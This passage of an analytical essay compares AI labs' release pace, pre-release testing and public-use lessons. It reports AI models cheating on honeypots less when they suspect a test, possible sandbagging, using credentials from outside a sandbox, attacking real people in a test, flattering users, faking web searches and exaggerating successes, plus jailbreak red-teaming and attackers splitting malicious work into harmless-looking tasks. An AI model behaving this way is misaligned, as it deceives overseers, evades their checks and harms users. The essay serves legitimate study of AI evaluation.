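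Google instead announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and released it to the public on 13 October. Gemini 4 Carbon followed on 10 November, Hydrogen on 12 November and Neon on 18 November. According to Mint's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon with Carbon-level performance at 3x speed*, Neon replaced Argon in the Gemini app's menu about five weeks after Argon became available there.

### Measuring the gaps

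The number of days between a lab's consecutive flagship releases is a rough measure of its pace. A flagship is a lab's leading general-purpose model, and its release date is the day it became available to the public or to ordinary developers. Each gap is counted in the year it ended. The median is the middle gap, or the average of the middle two if the number of gaps is even.

Google's 2026 dates come from its API change log and from Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. OpenAI's come from its *Changelog* and, where that has no entry, from endoflife.date, a site that tracks software versions. The 2023 dates are those of the companies' launch announcements, except for Bard's, which is the date it opened to the public.

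| Lab and year | Flagship releases | Gaps in days | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | ChatGPT (30 Nov 2022), GPT-4 (14 Mar), GPT-4 Turbo (6 Nov) | 104, 237 | 170.5 |
| OpenAI, 2026 | GPT-5.2 (11 Dec 2025), GPT-5.4 (5 Mar), GPT-5.5 (23 Apr), GPT-5.6 Sol (9 Jul), GPT-6 Astra (3 Sep), GPT-6.2 Astra (17 Nov) | 84, 49, 77, 56, 75 | 75 |
| Google, 2023 | Bard (21 Mar), PaLM 2 (10 May), Gemini 1.0 (6 Dec) | 50, 210 | 130 |
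| Google, 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro (18 Nov 2025), Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 Feb), Gemini 4 Argon (13 Oct), Gemini 4 Carbon (10 Nov) | 93, 236, 28 | 93 |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Claude (14 Mar), Claude 2 (11 Jul), Claude 2.1 (21 Nov) | 119, 133 | 126 |
| Anthropic, June to November 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (9 Jun), Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 (9 Nov) | 153 in total | 76.5 |

Google's three gaps in 2026 are 28, 93 and 236 days, so the median is 93. Anthropic's 2026 figure doesn't depend on the date of Fable 5.1, because the median of two gaps is their average. The figure covers only the Fable line and leaves out the Opus models that Anthropic released earlier in the year and alongside Fable.

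OpenAI was the slowest of the three labs in 2023, although the origins claim predicts that Google should have been, since DeepMind's scientific habits were then fresh. In 2026 Google had the longest median gap, but only by two or three weeks, and that median rests on three gaps. Gemini 3.5 Pro did not appear during Google's 236-day gap. All three labs had shorter gaps in 2026 than in 2023, which suggests that a shared cause was speeding them up.

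Google looks slow if only flagships count, but as fast as OpenAI if smaller general-purpose models count too. Including those models, but not versions made only for chat, coding, images or speech, lowers the 2026 median to 27 days for OpenAI and 25.5 for Google.

Gaps also don't show how long a lab held each model before release, which is closer to what the claim is about. OpenAI kept GPT-4 for about seven months after training. The Free Press Journal's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* reports that thousands of Google employees were using Argon before the public could. Labs rarely publish when training ended, so outsiders can't properly compare how long they held their models.

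### Shared beginnings, different choices

OpenAI doesn't fit the claim well because it also began with games. Its staff built Gym, a Dota team and a robot hand before they put GPT-3 on sale in 2020. Treating language models as OpenAI's real origin would save the claim only if the starting date were chosen to fit each lab, because DeepMind was also building language models by 2021.

The former DeepMind employee's essay offers a better explanation, which has little to do with games. In 2019 many people thought OpenAI lacked a clear focus, so it had something to prove, and most of its leaders had spent their careers shipping products.

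People who worked on the same models at OpenAI later made very different release decisions. Anthropic's founders held back the first Claude and then tied later releases to safeguards. Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, which had no product for its first two years. OpenAI kept releasing models early.

The same thing happened in the other direction with DeepMind's former staff. Arthur Mensch told Sifted that he had left because the company was "not innovative enough", and his new company, Mistral, released a language model within three months. Another founder who had left DeepMind blamed Google's size and stock market listing for "a lot of worry around releasing something to users that's not perfect". Both founders still had their DeepMind training, but they no longer worked for Google.

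### xAI and Meta

Elon Musk announced xAI in July 2023, and the company had a chatbot, Grok, by early November. Musk already owned the social network X, which gave xAI a place to release Grok and a stream of new posts for the chatbot to draw on. Grok went first to a small group of testers and then, in December, to X's highest-paying subscribers. xAI has since published the weights of two older models, Grok-1 and Grok 2.5, but offers its newest ones only as hosted services.

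xAI fits the origins claim better than any other lab does. In July 2025, after the company changed Grok's instructions, the chatbot praised Hitler in replies on X. xAI launched Grok 4 the next day and apologised for the posts three days after that. It published no report on the model's safety tests until August, and researchers at rival labs criticised it for that. With a social network attached, xAI could put each new version in front of millions of people at once, and it could see the failures there too, as could everyone else.

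But xAI was also the newest of these labs, and a company that is behind has a reason to hurry whatever its origins. It hasn't always been quick, either. Musk promised Grok 3 by the end of 2024, but it arrived in February 2025.

Meta has the strongest product background of the labs, though its AI research lab, founded in 2013, worked much like a university department. As the claim predicts, Meta opened its chatbot BlenderBot to the American public in August 2022, before ChatGPT existed. But after Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025, Meta rebuilt its AI team and went a year before releasing Muse Spark. Google had a similarly long gap in 2026. Both companies had billions of users and strong commercial reasons to release, but neither had a flagship it thought good enough.

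Meta had recovered by September 2026. Its Muse Spark 1.3 passed all of Google's models on a widely watched index, and Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, responded by writing "gemini who?" on X.

### Money, exposure, computing power and rivals

Rivals' launches explain when a lab releases better than its origins do. OpenAI released GPT-4 on the same day that Anthropic released Claude. Google announced Bard one day before Microsoft presented a chatbot for its search engine, Bing. In November 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released flagships within nine days. That summer, Alphabet had told investors it would move to almost monthly releases, which Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* read as a response to OpenAI and Anthropic.

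Some of these coincidences mean little. Monitorul de Galati's *Google lansează Gemini 4 Argon* noted that Argon reached the public one day after Meta announced Muse Wonder Full, but Google had announced Argon almost two weeks before that. Competition also can't make an unfinished model ready. Google was under heavy pressure all summer and still didn't release Gemini 3.5 Pro.

Computing power helps to explain that failure. Changing a large Pro model takes far more of it than changing a Flash model, so Google's teams could try several approaches to Flash at once. Customers were also using more of Google's capacity, with its API handling about 22 billion tokens a minute in the second quarter of 2026, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier. But the amount of computing power a lab owns is a poor guide to how fast it releases. In 2023 one analyst firm called Google the most "compute-rich" company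 in the world, and three years later Google had the longest gap between flagship releases of the three labs.

OpenAI needed revenue, which explains why it sold access to GPT-3 when DeepMind sold nothing to the public. DeepMind earned its money mainly by selling services to the rest of Alphabet and had made a profit since 2020, so it could publish papers and wait to release products. Google could also wait, until ChatGPT threatened its search business.

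Ownership and reputation explain the period before that. Google had much more to lose from a chatbot's mistakes than a start-up did, as Bard's advertisement showed. This applied equally to Brain and DeepMind, so it accounts for both LaMDA and Sparrow, which the labs' origins cannot. Once Google had more to lose by waiting, it abandoned its caution about chatbots within months.

These causes are hard to separate with so few labs. In *Plotting AI model release cadence*, SwiftAlerts (2026) counted releases up to June and warned that a faster pace might reflect more funding, better management or a decision to ship more often, as well as AI that helps to build its successors. The last of these would also speed up every leading lab at once.

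### What the early years still explain

Before 2023, labs that started out closed released to fewer people at first, but this pattern doesn't hold for the strongest models of 2026. Google gave Argon to selected software defenders first, through a programme called Fairwind, as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview and OpenAI with GPT-6 Astra. Google also gave the US government early access, according to The Korea Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026). The three labs have different histories but chose nearly the same first step because their models were all unusually good at hacking.

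There is better evidence that a lab's origins affect what it chooses to study. DeepMind's early success with scored problems led it to AlphaFold and probably delayed its move to large language models. Those choices affected release, because a Go program gives a company no product to offer the public. By 2023 DeepMind had language models, and its origins no longer limited it in this way.

DeepMind's past now has less influence even on the choice of research problems. After the merger, managers began to judge research projects partly by their value to Gemini, according to *Google DeepMind After the Merger*. Jayakumar thought the change was right but said it had lowered morale among people DeepMind had hired to do something else. Hassabis now plans to spend more of his time at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that grew out of AlphaFold. John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with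 him for that work, has left for Anthropic.

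## What closed tests miss and what public use reveals

The labs now put new flagship models through broadly similar tests before release. These tests catch many problems, but ordinary users often find others within days. Extra months of testing help only if the lab would have found those problems in that time.

### How a lab tests a model before release

Many tests measure what a model can do. Testers set tasks whose answers they already know, or can check by running a program, and count the successes. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026, by having it search for 1,829 already published software flaws. The model found 89.6 per cent of them, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

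There is no answer key for how much a model would help with a biological threat, so Anthropic had specialists work with Mythos 5.2 on two scenarios, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one involving rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, but graders have so far scored no report above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model stayed below the next biology threshold, but complains that nobody knows what score would have crossed it.

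Testers also act as hostile users and try to make a model break its rules, which the industry calls red teaming. The most valuable thing they can find is a universal jailbreak. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* records that the institute's testers needed several hours to find one in newer models, compared with minutes for the previous generation. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

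A model can misbehave without provocation, so labs also give it tools, put it in an invented situation and watch what it does. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models act as research assistants inside a frontier lab to see whether they would sabotage safety research. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of the scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5.

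Outsiders repeat some of this work. METR, the UK institute and Frontier Design all tested Mythos 5.2 before its release, although METR had an early version that was better at AI research than the one customers got. OpenAI went further in November 2026 and signed agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models from inside the company. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Apollo is sending a team of six for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove findings merely because they are unflattering.

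The last step is often an A/B test, in which the company gives the new model to a small share of its users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. This is a limited form of public use, but the company decides which reactions to count.

### Days instead of months

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* relays that they sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. The word "reckless" came from a current tester, who thought more powerful models called for more caution. Someone who had tested GPT-4 told the *Financial Times* that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

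OpenAI answered that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". A few days later, OpenAI published a version of its Preparedness Framework that relied on automated tests to keep up with more frequent releases, alongside slower studies by experts.

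Automated testing works well for known problems, since a computer can rerun thousands of old test questions overnight. It helps less with dangers that nobody has thought to write a question about, such as those that took two months to find in GPT-4. The British jailbreak figures also suggest that testers need more time. If a skilled attacker now needs hours to do what used to take minutes, a short test that finds nothing may have ended too soon.

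### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's clearest account of a testing failure is about the flattering version of GPT-4o that it withdrew in April 2025. The company had run its tests, and most of the results were good.

The problem began in reinforcement learning, where OpenAI scores ChatGPT's answers on several reward signals. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) concludes that together they weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

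Before launch, the new version did well on OpenAI's standard test questions, including those on personality and general usefulness. The small group of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, although its published rules for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a launch mainly covered harm by malicious users, but a flattering chatbot can also harm users with no bad intentions.

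Some of the staff whose job was to talk to each new model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, though none flagged sycophancy specifically. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers, and it launched the model.

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. People quickly posted examples of absurd praise, but the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT supplied slogans celebrating hunger to a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for encouragement.

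By Sunday OpenAI knew it had a problem. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before every conversation. The change took effect quickly and removed much of the flattery. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was its testers' judgement. It also added tests for sycophancy, planned to let volunteers try some models before launch, and committed to announcing even small updates. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected people to find the change subtle.

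The episode is weaker evidence for early release than it seems. Users found the fault in two days, but OpenAI could have found it earlier with a simple sycophancy test or by trusting its own testers. The A/B test also used real users, but it was misleading because it measured whether they liked the answers. Many users were attached even to the version of GPT-4o from before the April update. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 that August, so many people protested that the company quickly brought it back for paying customers.

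### Models that recognise a test

A tester also has to assume that a model would act the same way outside the test. That assumption has become doubtful because models now often recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures it by showing a model the record of a conversation or coding session and asking whether it comes from a test or from real use. The collection has 746 records, 413 of them from tests.

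A model's ability to recognise a test matters less if the model doesn't use it. Other researchers therefore read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, and some look for signs of recognition in its internal activity. These methods give very different figures, even for one model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. Anthropic used a stricter standard in its own audits, counting only transcripts in which the model's internal activity linked its awareness of a test to something it chose to do. These made up 43 per cent of the total, up from 32 per cent for Claude Opus 5.

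The 43 per cent figure is more worrying than the 96 per cent one, since a careful model might consider every time whether it is being tested and then ignore the possibility. But the 43 per cent figure doesn't measure whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. The forum user cheema (2026) makes this objection in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and argues that readers of Anthropic's system card cannot tell how far to discount its safety results.

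A small experiment on Fable 5.2, the version of the same model with stricter filters, suggests that the discount could be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a honeypot, a task with a planted opportunity to cheat, and it cheated in 34 per cent of attempts. When a line at the start of the prompt identified the task as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the figure fell to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls the results tentative.

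Models don't always behave better when they suspect a test. OpenAI reported in *How we measure alignment* that models which reason a lot about how they are being assessed respect warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. It says this is because behaviour depends partly on what the model thinks the test is for. In *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that control robots, one model suspected a simulation and reasoned that the correct response might be to refuse a dangerous instruction to pour a liquid. It then decided that the test probably required pouring, and poured the liquid. Across the whole study, though, the three open-weight models were less often unsafe when they suspected a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was unsafe 24 per cent of the time when it suspected a test and 39 per cent when it didn't.

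A model can also mistake real people for simulated ones, as Mythos 5 did in July 2026 when it attacked real people during a British test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it acknowledged that an attack would harm real people. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as evidence of a fault even if the model thought it was in a simulation.

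A model that recognises a capability test could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic thinks a model might do this to avoid behaving dishonestly in the exercise, or to seem harmless so that the company will deploy it or monitor it less. Anthropic also conceded that its models may recognise tests more consistently than it has measured.

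Outside testers who see only a model's answers would struggle to detect any of this. Apollo Research (2026) argues that they need access to the model's internal workings, like the access Anthropic's staff have. Testers could then alter the internal activity associated with recognising a test and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

### Tests built from real conversations

Another response is to make tests harder to recognise. The UK AISI has built a tool that imitates the setting where a company would deploy a model, and Anthropic now bases some of its scenarios on records of its staff's work. OpenAI's researchers went further and used real ChatGPT traffic.

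Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecast how often an unreleased model will misbehave by testing it on conversations that people had with an earlier model. They remove identifying details, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about a tool. The share of bad replies is the forecast, which the researchers can check against real use after the release. They used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

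Because the conversations are real, they contain few signs of a test. The table compares GPT-5.2 in ordinary ChatGPT use and in conventional tests. A monitor looked for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about whoever is overseeing or grading the work.

| Sign of evaluation awareness | Real conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model classifies the record as a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
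| The model writes that someone is testing its alignment | 0.018% | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) |
| The model reasons about its overseers | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

On all three measures, the simulated conversations came within 2.6 times the rate for real ones. The detector mostly recognised conventional tests by their format, such as exam-style questions.

When the rate of a misbehaviour rose by at least half or fell by at least a third after a release, the simulation correctly predicted the direction 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, on the categories that both covered. But the forecasts for GPT-5.4, which Williams and colleagues fixed before looking at how it behaved in public, were on average no better than assuming the rates would stay the same as the previous model's, mainly because many rates hardly changed.

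The worst miss was calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and acts as if it had done a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and live set-ups, which engineers can reduce. But their audit would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it.

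Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and websites that change, and testers can't let an unreleased model act on live systems. Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the responses of the agent's tools, using the original records and a copy of the code from the time of the session. When they asked a third model to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time, close to chance. A stronger model might notice more. OpenAI expects this problem to recur with each generation.

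A disaster that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million. Old conversations also can't show what people will do with an ability that no earlier model had, such as Astra's skill at breaking into computers. The method also needs real conversations. Outsiders can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, but their forecasts are less accurate. A lab that has never released a model to the public would have only its own staff's sessions. Better closed testing therefore depends partly on earlier releases, which supports OpenAI's argument for releasing in steps, at least for chatbots.

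### What companies learned from public use

OpenAI learned from GPT-3 that people misuse models in ways their developers did not plan for. Since then, frontier labs have built teams to find such misuse, and their threat-intelligence reports describe cases that testing a model with a list of forbidden questions would probably have missed.

In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In November it reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 targets. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The attackers had told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security company and had divided the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude also exaggerated its successes and sometimes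 invented passwords, which slowed the attackers down. Prothom Alo reported that in September 2026 Anthropic published further cases involving weapons development, surveillance and fraud.

A tester who checks single requests for danger could approve every step of such an operation. Anthropic noticed the pattern by looking across accounts, but by then the attackers had broken into some of their targets. Anthropic also saw only what happened on its own servers.

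Public use also shows how common a problem is. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent seemed unusually attached to the chatbot. The company then claimed 800 million weekly users, so the estimates imply about 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning or intent and 560,000 with possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so the estimates could change considerably. They also can't show whether ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since any group of 800 million people includes many in crisis.

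Even so, closed testing could not have produced these numbers, and they led OpenAI to add emotional reliance and psychiatric emergencies to the standard checks for every new model. The company also consulted more than 170 mental health experts. It had already admitted in August that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could weaken as a conversation grew longer.

Microsoft had learned much the same thing two and a half years earlier.

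### Harm in the meantime

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft began letting people from a waiting list try a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. The chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4, and within days it was insulting and threatening some users. It told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist who talked to it for two hours, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft found that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and on 17 February it limited each conversation to five. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab".

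That is doubtful, because a tester can hold a two-hour conversation without the public's help, and people in India had complained on Microsoft's own support forum about a rude trial version months before. Microsoft's limited launch did keep the harm small and easy to correct. It also made the lesson about long conversations public, but that didn't oblige anyone to test for the fault, and the lesson had not protected ChatGPT's users by 2025.

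xAI had less excuse with Grok. The update that preceded its posts praising Hitler in July 2025 was meant partly to make it "less politically correct", as PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* recounts. xAI traced the posts to instructions that were live for 16 hours and led Grok to echo extremist posts on X. At the end of that year, X users began asking Grok to undress women in photographs, and it often complied. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that it made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, some of them apparently of children. The women had not signed up for an experiment with Grok, and many people could have predicted the result.

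The most serious allegations concern suicides. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died that April, sued OpenAI. They allege that over several months GPT-4o discussed suicide methods with their son and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility and replied in court that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had got around its safeguards. He died about two weeks before the flattering update, so that version cannot have caused his death.

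Seven more lawsuits followed in November, four of them over suicides. They accuse OpenAI of squeezing months of safety tests on GPT-4o into one week in May 2024 to launch ahead of Google. A court would have to decide whether longer testing would have helped. Even six months of testing might have missed the danger if the tests consisted mostly of short exchanges.

### When society is the laboratory

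David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) and called it the dilemma of control. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it has become slow and expensive. Collingridge advised people to choose technologies whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply, as he did not think better forecasting would solve the dilemma.

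A hosted chatbot does fairly well by this standard, since OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update in about a day, while published weights do very badly. But Collingridge was also thinking of dependence, which builds up even if the developer keeps full control of the servers. Within 15 months of GPT-4o's launch, customers protesting its loss had made an ordinary product change difficult.

Ibo van de Poel, a Dutch philosopher of technology, starts from the same uncertainty. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), he argues that introducing such a technology is a kind of experiment on society and should be judged as one. He adapts the principles of medical ethics into 16 conditions, including that there be no other reasonable way to gain the knowledge. The experimenters should contain the risks, scale up deliberately, monitor the results and be willing to stop. People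 should know they are taking part, have some influence and be able to withdraw, and a democratically legitimate body should have approved the experiment. Vulnerable people need extra protection, and any harm should be reversed or compensated.

The GPT-4o update meets the conditions on monitoring and stopping. It fails the condition on other ways of learning, because OpenAI could have written a sycophancy test. The company also expanded from a small trial to hundreds of millions of people in two days without telling them in advance, and gave no special protection to users in distress. Van de Poel doesn't treat his conditions as a pass-or-fail test, and few products would meet them all. The comparison is still useful because OpenAI could have met several of them with little effort.

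Neither account specifies how fast to adopt a new technology. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, economists at MIT, studied that question in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, a new technology makes each sector more productive, and its productivity grows faster than the old technology's. But it may also lead to a disaster, and nobody knows at first whether it will. If the disaster happens, some sectors cannot switch back in time. The damage grows with the technology's power.

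Each year without a disaster is some evidence that the technology is safe. Suppose people begin with a 20 per cent belief that it is dangerous, and that a dangerous technology would cause its disaster at a rate of 0.2 a year. After t years without one, the belief falls to

0.2 × e^(−0.2t) / (0.8 + 0.2 × e^(−0.2t))

or about 8 per cent after five years. Society therefore does best to adopt the technology slowly, beginning where a disaster would do little damage, and to speed up as the evidence accumulates. Companies left to themselves adopt it too fast, because they don't pay for all the harm. A single tax or rule for the whole economy helps but usually isn't enough, since the risks differ by sector.

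Acemoglu and Lensman also find that, if the possible damage is large enough, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly. Faster improvement raises the benefits, but it also raises what a disaster would destroy. This finding conflicts with the usual commercial instinct and with the shorter gaps between flagship releases in 2026.

The result depends on where the evidence comes from. In the basic model, people learn as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. OpenAI argues that they learn from use, and the figures on mental distress support this. If so, some early adoption is worth its risks for the information it brings, though this favours small trials in low-risk settings over a launch to everyone. The model also assumes that someone can choose which sectors adopt the technology first, but a teenager can use a general chatbot as a counsellor on the day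 it opens to the public.

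## Does holding a model back buy useful time?

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, waiting helps because people learn over time whether a technology is dangerous. When the danger is a model that can break into computers, waiting can also give people time to repair their software. The useful part of a delay is the interval between the day defenders get the model and the day attackers get one about as good:

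head start = (first day attackers can use a comparable model) − (first day defenders can)

The developer decides when the head start begins, but a rival can end it by publishing a comparable model without effective safeguards. If that happens after 10 weeks, the head start lasts 10 weeks even if the developer withholds its own model for 20. Defenders also have to use that time to find flaws, confirm that they are real, write fixes and install them wherever the software runs. An attacker can still exploit a flaw on any system where the fix has not been installed.

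### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted it to the software defenders in Project Glasswing, including Microsoft, Cisco, Amazon's cloud business AWS, Mozilla (which makes the Firefox browser) and the security company Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and later admitted 150 more organisations. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic expected other models to acquire the same cyber skills and wanted defenders to have them first.

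How useful it was to hold Mythos Preview back depends partly on how far ahead it was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from turning it into a working attack. It combines about fifteen hacking tests, most of which measure the second skill, and estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the trend. Some people had thought the two models were about equal, partly because several testers had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

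The evidence of a large improvement in finding flaws is less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262 per cent above the 2025 level. But Glasswing also brought a surge in spending, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Mozilla, however, considered the model as good as elite security researchers.

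This difference strengthens the case for restricting the model. Attackers need working attacks, and Mythos Preview was far ahead at producing them. Defenders mostly need to find flaws, which they could have started doing with older models. The model's skill at exploitation still helped them, because a working attack proves that a flaw is real. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and Palo Alto Networks also learned which minor flaws the model could combine into a serious attack, so they knew which to fix first.

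### Thousands of flaws and 217 fixes

Anthropic reports some of the flaws itself to open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain, and keeps a public ledger of them. The security firm VulnCheck, which has followed Glasswing since April, published a harsh assessment on 9 November. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) uses the ledger's figures for 2 November, when Anthropic had 37,966 findings but had listed only 7,349 individually.

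| Status of the listed findings | Number |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Duplicate of a known flaw | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |

The number of findings reported to maintainers comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic added 11,813 findings and marked 15 more as fixed.

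The figure of 217 is probably too low. VulnCheck itself has found 442 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of software flaws) that credit Anthropic. The German site KIberblick compared VulnCheck's claims with Anthropic's data and concluded that only part of the criticism holds. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it leaves out whatever Microsoft or Cisco found and quietly fixed in their own products. Those fixes may be the project's main achievement, but outsiders can't count them.

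Even so, the backlog is large. VulnCheck's 442 entries come to about 63 a month. At that rate, maintainers would need more than six years to fix the 4,866 reported flaws that are waiting.

VulnCheck also notes that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 flaws, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could also mean that defenders fixed the flaws in time, which was the aim of the project. The rise in duplicates, from two in the September ledger to more than 1,600 in November, is more worrying. VulnCheck had warned that other people would find the same flaws if Anthropic's reports sat too long, and if other defenders can find them, attackers probably can too.

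The bottleneck is the number of people available to review possible flaws. On 8 October Anthropic said it had found more than 29,000 but had manually reviewed only about 6,000. It then launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a search of their own code and check the results, which moves the work to people who were already overloaded. Of 34 reports that curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, had checked by early November, 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones. Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, complained in May that its private security mailing list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*.

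Then users have to install the fix. Gunnar Hellekson of the software company Red Hat estimates that the largest American companies take more than 40 days on average to patch a critical flaw, according to TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk*.

### When attackers caught up

On 9 June, 63 days after announcing Glasswing, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with filters on hacking. At Hellekson's pace, a large company would have needed about 40 days to install a fix, which left roughly three weeks to find the flaw, check it and write the fix.

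By then Anthropic already had competition. In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was close to Mythos Preview in hacking ability, but not equal to it. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had completed the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. No earlier model had completed it. UK AISI reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second simulated attack, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

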